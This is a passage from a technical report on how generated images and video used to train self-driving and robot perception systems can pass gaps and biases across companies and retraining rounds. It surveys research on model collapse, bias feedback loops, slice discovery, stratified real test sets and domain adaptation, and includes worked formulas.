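| Einride (self-driving trucks) | Developing and validating its driving system |
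| Volkswagen Group, led by Porsche | Turning fleet data into datasets and simulations for evaluating driving models |
| Agile Robots (industrial robots) | Teaching robots tasks such as picking and placing |

The descriptions of Waabi, Wayve and Foretellix come from the launch and may be out of date. NVIDIA also named the carmaker XPENG and robot makers such as 1X, Figure AI and Neura Robotics among the first adopters. PYMNTS's *Nvidia Ships the Foundation Model Physical AI Has Been Waiting For* adds Li Auto for vehicles, and Doosan Robotics, LG Electronics and Samsung for robots.

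Only some of these uses put generated images into training data. Searching real video does not, but if a shared search tool fails to recognise an unusual vehicle, several companies could miss the same clips. The Volkswagen project could affect testing more than training. NVIDIA expects it to cut repeated physical test drives by up to 90%, and real drives are one way to discover what a shared generator has left out.

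Some companies may share a driving model as well as a generator. Bolt, Volvo Cars and Mercedes-Benz are working with NVIDIA's Alpamayo driving software. According to The Decoder, NVIDIA intends manufacturers to use its largest Alpamayo model as a teacher to train smaller models for their cars. Those smaller models could inherit the teacher's mistakes even if each manufacturer uses its own footage.

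Some developers, including Wayve and Waymo, have their own world models. Mint's *China's Baidu launches AI model simulating road environment for robotaxis* reports that Baidu trains its Apollo Go robotaxis with its own model, Apollo World. Separate ownership lowers the risk of a shared gap but doesn't remove it, because the training data may still overlap.

None of these announcements and reports describes a correlated failure traced to Cosmos or another shared world model. Companies are unlikely to disclose one in a product launch, so the lack of disclosures is only weak evidence that none has happened. But adoption of a shared model is not, by itself, evidence of such a failure. To trace one, companies would need to record which version of a generator produced each training clip, then compare their systems' failures on the same real objects.

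## Retraining on generated data over several rounds

A generator's gaps can pass from one training round to the next, as well as from one company to another. Some developers now use a data engine, a repeated cycle in which they measure a system's weaknesses and use the results to choose which data to collect or generate for its next round of training. Whether the cycle closes gaps or widens them depends largely on which models the developers retrain and how much real data they keep.

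### How DriveDreamer-RSI chooses its next clips

Yao and colleagues ran three rounds of DriveDreamer-RSI, the loop that generates clips aimed at its detector's worst validation scenes. They started with a detector trained only on real nuScenes data. For each target scene, software marks up to four weak object categories and picks 16 training clips with a similar layout and similar movement of the car. The editing agent, which can only insert objects or change the weather, gets a report on whether each attempt worked. The researchers then train the detector on all the real data plus the generated clips from every round so far, and test it again to choose new targets.

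A language model also writes notes on which edits worked and which helped the detector, and the agent reads the notes in later rounds. Between the first and third rounds, mAP rose by 1.81 points with the notes and by 0.93 without them.

| Training data | Generated frames per real frame | mAP |
|---|---|---|
| Real only | 0 | 39.82 |
| Real and replayed scenes | 0.94 | 41.89 |
| Real and targeted clips, round 1 | 0.17 | 44.17 |
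| Real and targeted clips, round 3 | 0.48 | 45.98 |

Every detector made 24 passes through its training set, so those with more data trained for longer. That may explain some of the gain from targeted clips over real data alone, but not their gain over replay, which used the most frames. Targeted clips also raised the scores for bicycles, motorcycles and construction vehicles, which have the fewest labelled boxes in the training set. Replay lowered the score for bicycles and hardly changed the other two.

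The real data stays in the detector's training set throughout, and the researchers don't retrain the video generator on its own output. A fault in the generator therefore recurs in each round but doesn't get worse. The detector's exposure to the fault still increases, because generated frames rise from about 15% of its training set to 32%.

### Weaknesses that never become targets

The loop can detect a weakness only if that weakness lowers the score for a labelled category in the validation scenes. If no validation scene contains a truck hauling trees, such trucks never become a target. Children the detector misses may not become a target either, if it finds enough adults to keep the pedestrian score high. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a review, concludes that the signal used to check results limits how far such loops can improve, and that the loops pass on bias as readily as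 ability.

The agent can't repair every weakness the loop reveals. For example, poor detection at an unusual junction would lower the score, but the agent has no tool for changing the road.

The agent's notes could create another gap. The agent uses them to avoid insertions that tend to fail, such as a second bus where there is no room. In the third round, 86.9% of insertions succeeded with the notes and 66.1% without them, but the agent also tried fewer per scene with the notes (1.14, compared with 1.64). The notes prevent wasted attempts, but the agent could also learn from them to avoid objects that its image editor draws badly. In the first round, 86 of 431 retries after a failed insertion switched to a different category. A rising success rate could hide abandoned requests, so developers should keep a list of them.

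Removing the checks would be worse. When the agent planned all its edits in advance, 117 of 1,248 insertion attempts left the target area unchanged, but the software still accepted them. Their labels mark objects that aren't there, and a loop that keeps every clip would reuse those labels in every later round.

The data used to find weaknesses can also be artificial. In *Closed Loop Dynamic Driving Data Mixture for Real-Synthetic Co-Training*, Ruan, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained driving policies on about 85,000 real scenes plus 50,000 or 100,000 synthetic ones. In each of five rounds, they chose a new synthetic set with more scenes like those in which the policy had driven badly. The synthetic scenes were re-rendered from 3D reconstructions of real drives, not produced by a learned generator like the one in DriveDreamer-RSI.

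On a benchmark of difficult scenes, adding 100,000 targeted synthetic scenes to the training data raised one policy's driving score from 24.4 to 33.3, while adding 237,000 untargeted ones raised it to 30.2. On 12,146 real test scenes, targeting achieved almost the same score with less than half the synthetic data (84.5 against 84.4, compared with 81.5 for real training data alone). Its larger lead on the difficult benchmark is harder to interpret, because that benchmark combines 244 real scenes with 4,164 synthetic ones, and the loop also measured weaknesses on synthetic scenes.

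### Replacing real data or adding to it

Gaps can compound when developers retrain the generator on its own output. Suppose a generator draws a rare group, such as wheelchair users, at only 80% of the group's share in its training data. Let sₜ be the group's share of the training data after t rounds, divided by its original share. If each round's output replaces the previous training data, then

sₜ₊₁ = 0.8·sₜ.

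After five rounds, the group is at 0.8⁵, or 33%, of its original share. If half of each round's training data is real, then

sₜ₊₁ = 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8·sₜ,

which settles at 0.5/(1 − 0.4), or 83%.

A developer could instead keep the original real data and add an equal-sized batch of generated data each round. The real data then becomes a smaller and smaller part of the whole, and

sₜ = sₜ₋₁·(t + 0.8)/(t + 1).

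| Training data | Share left after 5 rounds | After 10 rounds | After 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated data replaces the old data | 33% | 11% | almost 0% |
| Half real in every round | 84% | 83% | 83% |
| Generated data added, no new real data | 74% | 66% | 43% |

Adding generated data is much safer than replacing real data with it, but in this example the group keeps shrinking unless real data makes up a steady share of each round's data.

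Model collapse is the progressive decline of models trained on their own output. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) compared replacing the old data with generated data and adding generated data to it. In one test, they trained variational autoencoders, a simple kind of image generator, on photographs of faces. When generated faces replaced the old data, the output became less varied until every face looked much the same. The decline was much slower when the researchers kept all the data. Major differences such as gender survived, but the generator seemed to stop producing glasses and accessories.

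Gerstgrasser and colleagues also proved a result for simple linear models. Over n rounds, the error caused by retraining grows in proportion to

- n, if generated data replaces the old data
- at most 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …, which never exceeds 1.65, if all data is kept.

If the training set grows just as fast but contains only generated data, the sum becomes 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, which has no upper limit. The amount of data alone therefore doesn't explain the benefit of keeping the old data.

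The proof is consistent with the steady loss in the table because it covers random errors, which partly cancel out, while the table is based on the assumption that every generator errs in the same direction. A limit on average error also guarantees little for a small group such as faces with glasses, since a generator can leave the glasses off without drawing most faces any worse.

Later theory supports the distinction between replacing and adding. But *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes* (2026) notes that one proof that training on mixed data is stable requires a large enough proportion of real data and a first generator that is already close to the real distribution. A generator that starts with a serious gap may not meet the second condition.

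Retraining can also reduce the variety within a group. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) found that diffusion models retrained on their own images increasingly copied their training examples. Selecting a more varied set of generated images reduced the copying. Without such selection, a developer who asks for 5,000 images of wheelchair users could get many near-copies of a few people. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) reports that rare cases become scarcer over successive rounds and that accuracy on rare classes declines.

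Retraining on generated images can damage a model even when most of the training set is real. *A Markovian View of Iterative-Feedback Loops in Image Generative Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which Bohacek and Farid repeatedly retrained Stable Diffusion 2.1 on sets that included its own pictures of faces. After five rounds, the faces it produced were badly distorted and looked alike, even when only 3% of the training images were generated. In the wheelchair example, a set that is 97% real would preserve more than 99% of the group's share. Real-data anchoring, keeping a fixed supply of real data in training or testing, can therefore preserve a group's share without guaranteeing good pictures of it.

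### When a model labels its next training set

Retraining in a loop can amplify bias even if every image is real. Taori and Hashimoto (2022) studied models that learn from labels made by earlier models in *Data Feedback Loops*. A self-driving developer would create such a loop by using its current detector to label new footage to train the next one.

In their set-up, the first model trains only on images labelled by people. Each round then adds m images labelled by people and k labelled by the current model, and the next model trains on everything collected so far. The researchers track a measure of bias, such as the share of people labelled female. If δ is the most by which a model's labels can differ from its training data on this measure, then

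bias amplification ≤ δ·(m + k)/m.

The formula can be derived from a simple case. Suppose the bias in the training data has risen by b, and each model adds δ. The model's labels are then off by b + δ, while people's labels add no bias. New data is therefore off by k(b + δ)/(m + k) on average. Bias stops growing when this average equals b, which happens at b = kδ/m. At that point, the model's labels are off by b + δ = δ(m + k)/m.

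If δ is 2 percentage points and the model labels 80% of new images, the bias can grow by at most 10 points. If it labels half, the limit is 4 points. If people label none of the new images, the formula gives no limit. The proof also assumes that δ doesn't increase as the dataset grows.

A model has a small δ if its labels match the proportions in its training data, a property Taori and Hashimoto call consistent calibration. It concerns the proportions of labels across many images, not the confidence of a single prediction. Suppose two-thirds of the women in a set of hospital photographs are nurses and one-third are doctors, but nothing in the pictures distinguishes them. A model that always picks the more likely label labels them all nurses, so the next training set contains too many nurses. Sampling labels at random in the original proportions leaves the balance unchanged.

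Sampling makes the loop more stable but individual labels less accurate. In this example, always choosing "nurse" is right 67% of the time, compared with 56% for sampling.

Strong guidance favours typical images, so it probably makes an image generator behave more like the model that always picks "nurse". In the earlier truck calculation, a guidance setting of 3 reduced the share of atypical trucks to 14% of its original value after one round, far less than the 80% assumed for wheelchair users.

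Taori and Hashimoto found both stable and unstable feedback loops. In their first experiment, they used small images, half of them of dogs, and the model labelled 80% of the new images in each round. After 90 rounds, the share of images labelled "dog" had risen by only 0.8 percentage points, and accuracy had improved because the training set was larger. The classifier behaved much like a sampler without being designed to.

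The other image test used photographs of activities that the dataset associates with women, such as cooking. About 70% of the human labels were "female", but the first model predicted "female" 90% of the time. After 16 rounds, this rose to 97% when the model labelled 80% of new images and 95% when it labelled half. Most of the distortion was therefore present before any feedback. With a δ of about 20 points, the formula's upper limit was above 100%, so it was not useful.

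### Why bias grows in some loops and shrinks in others

Generated images don't always make bias worse. In *Would Deep Generative Models Amplify Bias in Future Models?*, Chen, Hirota and colleagues (2024) replaced between 20% and 100% of the images in the COCO and CC3M collections with Stable Diffusion images. They then trained models to match images with text or write captions. The experiment had only one round of replacement, so no generator was trained on another generator's output.

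In one test, the models had to find the image that matched a caption. As the share of generated images rose, the performance gap between age groups widened, the gender gap narrowed, and the skin-tone gap stayed about the same. Half of the bias comparisons for the matching models showed no clear trend. Keeping some real images also helped preserve quality. One captioning model's score fell from 105.0 to 102.4 when 80% of its training images were generated, and to 84.6 when all of them were.

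Chen and colleagues suggest two reasons for the mixed results. The original collections were already skewed, so replacing them with equally skewed images would change little. Stable Diffusion also blurred many faces, which may have kept the models from learning cues about gender or age. A generator that rendered faces clearly would remove that benefit. The researchers also used the original captions as prompts, which probably preserved much of the variety in the real images, as recorded layouts do for driving video.

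In *Will the Inclusion of Generated Data Amplify Bias Across Generations*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2024) retrained their generators for up to ten rounds on three datasets, one of them in two versions. They trained each new generator on the original images plus recent generated ones, and trained classifiers on the growing mixture.

| Dataset | Accuracy over the rounds | Bias over the rounds |
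|---|---|---|
| Coloured digits, balanced or unbalanced colours | Mostly rose | Little change overall, but the weakest subgroups improved with some classifiers and declined with others |
| CIFAR images in 20 broad classes | Often fell | Gaps between subgroups narrowed for classifiers trained from scratch, but often widened for pretrained ones |
| Hard ImageNet, where backgrounds are misleading | Fell for larger classifiers | Classifiers relied less on the background |

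Gaps can narrow because the better-served groups lose more accuracy, so a narrower gap isn't necessarily an improvement. On the CIFAR images, one small classifier lost up to 20% of its accuracy. Image quality was also poor, and the results may not carry over to modern driving generators. The Fréchet distance for CIFAR images stayed above 200 in every round, compared with 22.65 for BicycleGAN's security labels.

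To explain the different directions, Zhang and colleagues propose that bias is multiplied in each round by

A = (1 − γ)·[1 + a + b(1 − q) + c·u].

Here γ is the classifier's ability to reduce bias, a reflects how hard the dataset's biases are to detect, q is image quality, and u is the generator's tendency to overproduce common cases. The constants b and c set the weights of q and u. Bias grows if A is above 1 and shrinks if it is below 1. If the part in square brackets is 1.2, a γ of 0.1 gives A = 1.08, and bias doubles in about nine rounds. A γ of 0.2 gives A = 0.96, and bias slowly declines.

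This formula is a conjecture, and the researchers didn't estimate its values from their experiments. In the formula, poor image quality normally increases bias, but the researchers also suggest that noise from poor images could reduce it, as blurred faces may have done in Chen and colleagues' work. The formula is more useful for deciding what to measure than for making forecasts.

Selection can also determine the direction. Wei and Zhang (2025), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data*, build on an earlier proof about loops in which users choose the images for the next round. If r(x) is the appeal of image x and users choose from a very large number of candidates, then

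pₜ₊₁(x) = pₜ(x)·e^(r(x)) / average of e^(r).

If the e^(r) of a kind of image is 80% of the average, that kind keeps 80% of its share in that round. This is the rate assumed for wheelchair users, and a filter that selects clear, typical pedestrians could have this effect on them. Mixing in real data limits the drift but doesn't remove it. Selecting for variety, or for objects that the detector misses, can have the opposite effect, as it does in DriveDreamer-RSI for the categories measured there.

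### Robot loops and false successes

Robot policies can create a more direct feedback loop, because a policy's actions determine which videos the world model generates next. If the world model wrongly shows an action succeeding, training rewards that action and the policy repeats it. To limit this, *HaWMPO* (2026) estimates how unreliable each generated run is and gives unreliable runs less weight.

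*VLAW* (2026) improves a robot policy and its world model together. In each round, the researchers run the policy on a real robot and add both successes and failures to the world model's training data. They also keep using the original robot recordings. As in PlayWorld, the failures are meant to keep the world model from predicting too many successes.

*Do Robotic World Models Really Follow Actions?* (2026) reproduced this method for two rounds, with a simulator in place of the real robot. Some generated runs appeared to make progress only because the robot's arm became distorted or its gripper disappeared. The researchers therefore recommend checking whether the video follows the robot's commands, as well as whether the task appears to succeed. They keep successful simulator runs from earlier rounds but replace the imagined runs each round with new ones from the updated world model, so old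 generated errors don't accumulate in the policy's training data.

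## Finding inherited gaps with error slices and real test sets

A data engine can only target a weakness that its tests measure separately, and developers can't measure errors on tree-hauling trucks separately unless someone has thought to label those trucks. Slice discovery searches for such weaknesses without those labels. A slice is a subset of the data with a shared property, such as images of children at night, and an error slice is one on which a model does unusually badly. The search has to use real images because generated ones may lack the cases the developer needs to find.

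### From scattered errors to a named weakness

Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Domino*, describe an early method for classifiers. It has three steps:

1. CLIP turns each real validation image into a list of numbers, so that images with similar content get similar lists.
2. A clustering method groups images that are alike in both content and errors.
3. Software compares each cluster's average with thousands of phrases and picks the best match as its description.

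In the second step, the weight that links an image to cluster j is proportional to

P(j)·P(z | j)·[P(y | j)·P(ŷ | j)]^γ,

where z is the image's list of numbers, y the correct label and ŷ the classifier's answer. Suppose two equally large clusters of pedestrian images fit an image's content equally well, and the classifier misses 80% of the pedestrians in one and 10% in the other. If it missed the pedestrian in this image too, the weights at γ = 1 are 0.8 and 0.1, so the image belongs 89% to the first cluster. At γ = 0, errors have no influence and the split is even. A very high γ would collect errors with nothing else in common.

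Eyuboglu and colleagues tested Domino in 1,235 settings with known weak slices, covering photographs, chest X-rays and brain recordings. Domino found 36% of the slices, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods.

As a fourth step, a developer needs to collect new real images that fit the description and measure the error rate on them. *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models* (Plumb, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) shows why, using the example of a classifier that is right on 90% of pictures of zebras with people. A discovery method could return only the 10% that the classifier gets wrong, so it would seem to fail on every such picture.

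Chance can also make a slice look like a real gap. If a model's true error rate is 10% everywhere, about 1.1% of slices with 20 images will show an error rate of 30% or more. A search through 3,666 such slices would find about 41 with error rates that high.

### Recovery rates and false discoveries

Plumb and colleagues planted known weaknesses in classifiers by training them on partly mislabelled images, then ran four discovery methods, including their own, PlaneSpot. The false discovery rate is the share of reported slices that match no planted weakness.

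| Method | Weaknesses found, synthetic shapes | False discoveries, synthetic shapes | Weaknesses found, real photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barlow | 43% | 3% | 9% |
| Spotlight | 79% | 9% | 14% |
| Domino | 64% | 7% | 38% |
| PlaneSpot | 88% | 2% | 48% |

All four methods found less on real photographs, even with a more lenient matching rule. The researchers couldn't calculate false discoveries for the photographs, because a classifier may have real weaknesses that nobody planted. The methods also did worse when a classifier had several weaknesses, and were generally worse at finding narrowly defined ones. A detector trained on generated data could easily have many narrow gaps.

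Newer methods handle object detectors. *HiBug2* (Chen, Zhao and Xu, 2025) reverses the order of work. A language model that accepts images first tags them for properties such as pose, background and lighting, and software then searches for combinations of tags with poor results. To save time, the search drops any combination with fewer than ten images, which would remove most of the rare objects discussed here. HiBug2 is also designed to predict weak slices missing from the validation set, on which some classifiers' performance fell by up to 64.6%.

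*GH-ESD* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) starts from written hypotheses, such as "bicycle partially occluded by a person". A vision-language model scores how well each object fits a hypothesis, and the method keeps the hypothesis if errors become more common as the score rises. Zhang, Wang and colleagues tested it on detector errors in about 12,000 real images, including 3,769 from the driving dataset KITTI. GH-ESD reported 102 slices, of which 74% matched a weakness that experts had defined, and covered 90% of those weaknesses. HiBug2 reported 3,666 slices, of which 36% matched, and covered 71% of the weaknesses.

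Both rates are probably too low for ordinary use. The researchers replaced the detectors' answers with correct ones for every object outside the defined slices, so the data contained no errors outside those slices that could mislead a search. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had helped write GH-ESD's hypotheses, also judged the matches.

Most of GH-ESD's success came from hypotheses that the language model proposed from general knowledge. With these alone, 62% of the ten best-fitting objects per slice were correct, compared with 21% for hypotheses drawn from the images and 73% for both together. This is encouraging for finding inherited gaps, because a developer can add hypotheses from an audit of the generator. But the validation set still needs enough examples to test each hypothesis, and one, cars severely hidden by trees, remained unresolved because too few images fitted it.

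### Slices of driving data

In *Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions*, Gannamaneni, Rao and colleagues (2025) base their slices on the operational design domain, the written description of where and when a system is meant to work. CLIP tags each pedestrian for properties such as age and clothing colour, and software searches for combinations of up to two properties for which the model performs poorly. For a detector tested on BDD100K, the worst of the top five slices contained 14% of the pedestrians and had an estimated error rate of 22%, compared with about 6% overall.

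The tags are often wrong. The researchers checked 60 pedestrians per property by hand and found that on RailSem19, a set of railway scenes, only 42% of the people CLIP tagged as young really were. CLIP also found only 55% of the construction workers there. If c and a are the error rates for people tagged as children and adults, and p and q are the shares of those tags that are right, then

true error rate for children = [c·q − a·(1 − p)] / (p + q − 1).

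The railway figures were p = 0.42 and q = 0.97. If a detector missed 30% of the people tagged as children and 12% of those tagged as adults, the true miss rate for children, after correcting for wrong tags, would be 57%, nearly twice the measured rate.

The formula assumes that the detector is no more likely to miss children whom CLIP mistags than those it tags correctly, but Gannamaneni and colleagues found that this kind of assumption doesn't always hold. They also excluded pedestrians who appear small in the image, partly because neither CLIP nor people could tag them reliably. This leaves out distant children, whom detectors are especially likely to miss.

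A slice can also be too small to measure recall reliably. *VISLIX* (2025) describes engineers inspecting 13 slices of a car detector's results, one of them mostly mistakes at an airport. An engineer also searched for cars in snow and adjusted the results to form a slice with 27% recall. The reported figures imply that the detector found 3 of 11 cars. Even if the engineer had chosen those cars at random, the true recall could be anywhere from about 6% to 61%.

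### When the search tool has the generator's blind spots

CLIP and many image generators learned from captioned web pictures, and some generators use CLIP's text encoder to process prompts. If those pictures rarely show powered wheelchairs, a generator may not draw them and CLIP may not distinguish them from other things. Suppose a validation set has 2,000 pedestrians, 20 of them in powered wheelchairs, and a detector misses 12 of those 20 and 10% of everyone else. A cluster of just those 20 would have a 60% miss rate. But if CLIP's embeddings scatter them among the other pedestrians, no cluster stands out, and the overall miss rate is 10.5%, barely above the 10% for everyone else.

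There is good evidence that generators and CLIP share faults. In *Mass-Producing Failures of Multimodal Systems with Language Models*, Tong, Jones and Steinhardt (2023) searched for pairs of sentences that differ in meaning but look almost identical to CLIP's text encoder, such as "a shelf with a few books" and "a shelf with many books". They used the patterns in these pairs to write new ones, and five image generators made errors on 80.0% of the new pairs, compared with 20.5% for a baseline. When they looked for pairs relevant to self-driving cars, CLIP confused sentences that differed in negation, timing or spatial position. Shared training data also matters. According to *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (2025), 60% to 70% of the gender bias in both CLIP and Stable Diffusion can be predicted from how often people perceived as men or women appear with particular concepts in the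 LAION-400M image collection.

Neither study ran slice discovery on a detector trained with generated data, so neither tested whether shared faults keep the method from finding the generator's gaps. Eyuboglu and colleagues raised a similar question about biased embeddings and left it for future work.

Newer tools for generating data and finding errors can also rely on the same model. Meng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *OMNIDRIVE*, use the vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL to interpret prompts for a driving generator and to criticise its video during training. GH-ESD uses the same model to decide which objects fit a hypothesis. Meng and colleagues warn that the model may miss fine artifacts, and a developer who used both systems would have that weakness in both the generator's training and the search for errors.

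A developer could test this directly using a gap they already know about. They would add real examples of it to the validation set without marking them, then run slice discovery separately with CLIP, the detector's own features, and an image model trained without captions, such as DINOv2. If only CLIP failed to group the examples, the shared training would be a likely cause.

In Eyuboglu and colleagues' tests on photographs, replacing CLIP's features with the trained classifier's own lowered the share of correct images among each slice's top ten by nearly 15 percentage points. The drop was much smaller when the weakness came from a misleading correlation, since a model that relies on a cue has to represent it. The detector's own features may therefore work better for finding a shortcut, such as the road worker's vest, than for finding an object it has never learned.

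### Building a stratified real test set

A developer who already suspects a gap can test for it with a stratified test set, which contains a fixed number of real examples from each group (stratum) of interest. The operating area should supply some strata, such as rain at night, roadworks and local stop signs. Audits of the generator should supply others, such as road workers without vests, people in powered wheelchairs and trucks hidden by their loads. Confirmed error slices can supply more.

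If a detector misses a share p of a stratum, the chance that it misses none of n independent examples is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% gives

n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p.

If a model misses none of n examples, the 95% upper bound on its miss rate is about 3/n, so a bound of 1% requires about 300 examples. The same bound requires 473 examples if the model misses one, and 628 if it misses two. The developer should choose the number of examples in advance, because adding more until the result looks good makes the bound meaningless. If 20 strata are each tested on 300 examples, at least one will probably show no misses by chance, even if the true miss rate is 1% in all of them.

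Single-image detectors fall far short of this standard for some groups. The best ones in Li and colleagues' tests missed about a quarter of the labelled children. At that miss rate, 300 examples give a margin of error of about five percentage points either way, enough to reveal a large gap.

Random sampling finds rare cases slowly. If a wheelchair user appears in one frame in a thousand, a developer needs about 300,000 random frames to expect 300 examples, and about 330,000 to be 95% sure of getting them. Searching the fleet's logs is faster, but a search that relies on CLIP may return only the typical cases that CLIP recognises. Location records, reports from test drivers and staged recordings are less likely to have this problem.

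Neighbouring video frames can't make up the numbers. They show the same person in the same clothes and light, so a detector that misses the person in one frame will probably miss them in the next. A rough formula for the effective number of examples is

effective n = n / [1 + (m − 1)·ρ],

where m is the number of frames per encounter and ρ is the correlation between errors in the same encounter. If 300 frames come from ten encounters of 30 frames each and ρ is 0.8, they are worth about 12 independent examples. With no misses, the upper bound is then above 20% instead of 1%.

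It is safer to count each encounter once, for instance as a miss if the detector doesn't report the person before the car would have to brake. The 300 encounters should involve different people, places and days. Developers should also keep all the frames from a drive in either the training set or the test set, or the detector will be tested on people who were in its training data.

The report should give each stratum's number of examples, number of misses and upper bound. An average over all strata could hide a failure, as it did with the tree-hauling trucks.

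### Isolating the generator's effect

To find out whether the generator caused a high miss rate in one stratum, a developer has to train the same detector design with and without that generator's data, and again with data from another generator. Meng and colleagues made most of this comparison with the BEVFormer-S detector, which they tested on real nuScenes scenes.

| Training data | mAP |
|---|---|
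| Real | 34.7 |
| Generated by MagicDriveV2 | 31.9 |
| Generated by UniMLVG | 33.1 |
| Generated by OmniDrive | 36.8 |
| Real and generated by OmniDrive | 38.4 |

The generator clearly made a difference, but OmniDrive's lead over real data may come partly from the amount of data, because the researchers compared 20,000 generated clips with 700 real scenes. The scores are averages over the whole test set, so they can't show whether the detector got worse at anything rare. Meng and colleagues recommend a coverage and bias audit for any deployed system that uses OmniDrive's data, and warn that better detection scores are no substitute for real-world testing.

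A stratified version would use the same real data and training time in every run and repeat each run with several random seeds. The table shows how a developer might interpret a stratum's results.

| Miss rate in the stratum | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Higher with generator A than with real data alone, but not with generator B | A gap or fingerprint specific to A |
| Higher with both generators | A gap that both share, or too many ordinary frames |
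| Equally high in every run | A case that is hard to see or also missing from the real data |

The second row needs another control, because adding thousands of ordinary frames reduces the influence of rare ones even if the added frames are perfect. The developer could add the same number of ordinary real frames instead. If the miss rate rises just as much, flaws in the generated frames aren't the cause.

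Because every detector is tested on the same real objects, the developer can also compare them object by object. Suppose a detector trained only on real data misses 30 of 300 wheelchair users, and one trained with generated data misses 45. If 25 of those misses are shared, the first detector alone misses 5 and the second alone misses 20. If the two were equally good, a split at least that uneven would occur about once in 250 tests. This would be strong evidence that the second detector is worse on this group, but the developer would still need the repeated runs to rule out an unlucky training seed.

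## Reducing dependence on one generator

A developer who has traced a weakness to a generator can change how the detector processes generated images, use several generators, or rely more on real data. Which of these helps depends on whether the generator added an artifact to its images or left something out.

### Hiding the source from the network

Domain adaptation covers methods that help a model trained on one kind of data work on another. A common method adds a small network, the domain classifier, which tries to tell from the detector's internal features whether an image is real or generated. The detector trains to reduce

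L = L_task − λ·L_domain,

where L_task is its ordinary training loss, L_domain is the domain classifier's loss and λ sets the balance between them. Because of the minus sign, the detector benefits from features that make the domain classifier fail. If no classifier can identify the source from those features, the detector can't use the fingerprint as a shortcut either.

*Domain generalization and synthetic data in object detection* cites a study that found only limited gains for object detectors. Objects fill little of a typical image, so matching features across the whole image mostly matches the background. Later methods therefore also match the features of each candidate object.

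Matching can also go too far, as Lei, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Sim-and-Real Co-Training in Generative Robot Policies*, found. They trained robot policies on 50 human demonstrations of each task in the target setting and about 3,000 simulated ones. The data came from hand-built simulators and real robots, so the results are only suggestive for generated video. In their analysis, the influence of real data on an action is

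w·p_real / [w·p_real + (1 − w)·p_sim],

where w is the weight of real data in training. The terms p_real and p_sim measure how closely the current observation and action match each source. If the features of the two sources lie far apart, p_sim is near zero in a real scene, and the policy learns nothing from simulation. If they overlap completely, the policy can't tell the sources apart and may choose a simulated action in a real scene, such as a grip suited to a lighter mug.

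In a small controlled experiment, the degree of matching explained about half of the variation in error, compared with 20% for the mixing ratio. On robot tasks, a method that matched features while keeping the sources distinguishable raised success rates by roughly a further 20%. *Generalizable Domain Adaptation for Sim-and-Real Policy Co-Training* (Cheng, Ma and colleagues, 2025) reports gains of up to 30% on real robots from a different way of matching simulated and real features.

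Keeping real and synthetic data distinguishable matters less for a detector than for a robot policy. A pedestrian should get the same label in a real frame and a generated one, but the right grip for a robot may differ between simulation and reality.

### When matching aligns the wrong classes

Suppose half of the vehicles in a labelled generated set are trucks and half are cars, while 10% of those in an unlabelled real set are trucks. If training makes the two sets of features indistinguishable, a classifier must call the same share of each set "truck". A classifier that is perfect on the generated set will therefore call half of the real vehicles trucks, and at least 40% of its answers on real vehicles will be wrong. In general, for such a classifier,

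real error rate ≥ |share of trucks in generated set − share of trucks in real set|.

If the generated set has no trucks, the classifier never predicts "truck" and misses every real one, although its overall error could be only 10%. Labelled real examples of trucks would counteract this, but a developer who needs generated data for a rare class usually has few real examples of it.

*DeFed-GMM-DaDiL* (2026) warns that ignoring missing classes can make adaptation harmful. *Learning to Transfer Examples for Partial Domain Adaptation* (2019) describes the reverse case, where the labelled set has classes that the unlabelled set lacks. Most methods at the time were prone to doing worse than no adaptation, because they tried to match distributions that can't match.

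Even when both sets contain a class, an image's nearest match may belong to a different class. *DiffClass* (2024) includes a plot of image features in which two real ImageNet categories lie closer to each other than one of them does to its own generated copies. Matching each class separately avoids some of these errors but requires labels or reliable guesses for the real images. It also can't match a class that is missing from one of the sets.

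### Separate normalisation and frequency changes

Many image networks use batch normalisation, which rescales each internal feature x to (x − μ)/σ, where μ and σ are the feature's mean and standard deviation over a batch of training images. Suppose a feature averages 2 on real images and 3 on generated ones, with a standard deviation of 1 on each. In an equal mixture, the mean is 2.5 and the standard deviation is about 1.12. After normalisation, real images average −0.45 and generated ones +0.45, so the feature still differs by source. If each source is normalised with its own mean and standard deviation, both average 0.

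*Diversify, Don't Fine-Tune* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) tested separate normalization statistics for real and generated images by adding 2.4 million generated images to ImageNet. A ResNet-50 classifier scored 76.74% on real photographs when trained on real images alone, 78.32% with the generated images and shared statistics, and 78.93% with the generated images and separate statistics. The added images therefore contributed more than the separate statistics did. Separate statistics also raised the scores of two larger networks by 0.42 and 0.62 points.

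Normalising each source separately can remove useful information if the sources contain different things. Suppose a feature is 1 in frames with a pedestrian and 0 in other frames. If every generated frame contains a pedestrian and no real frame does, the feature's mean is 1 in the generated frames and 0 in the real ones. Subtracting each source's mean leaves 0 in every frame, so the detector can no longer use the feature to find pedestrians.

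After training a model only on generated images, a developer can recalculate its normalisation statistics on unlabelled real images, as *This dataset does not exist* (2019) proposed for GAN images. But *Mind the Gap Between Synthetic and Real* (2024) found that correcting the normalisation helped only slightly and didn't seem to explain the gap between models trained on generated images and those trained on real ones.

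Frequency methods change the images. The Fourier transform describes an image as a set of waves, each with an amplitude (its strength) and a phase (its position). Phase carries most of the structure, so software can alter the amplitudes without moving objects out of their labelled boxes. PASTA, described in *Domain generalization and synthetic data in object detection*, randomly varies the amplitudes because synthetic images vary too little at high frequencies. The review reports significant gains for detectors tested on real images.

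Random variation doesn't necessarily hide a generator's fingerprint. Suppose a wave has an amplitude of 10 in generated images and 0.1 in real ones. Multiplying each amplitude by a random number between 0.5 and 1.5 gives 5 to 15 for generated images and 0.05 to 0.15 for real ones, so the two are still easy to separate. Mixing the amplitudes of real and generated images works better, because both kinds of image then contain part of the generator's peak.

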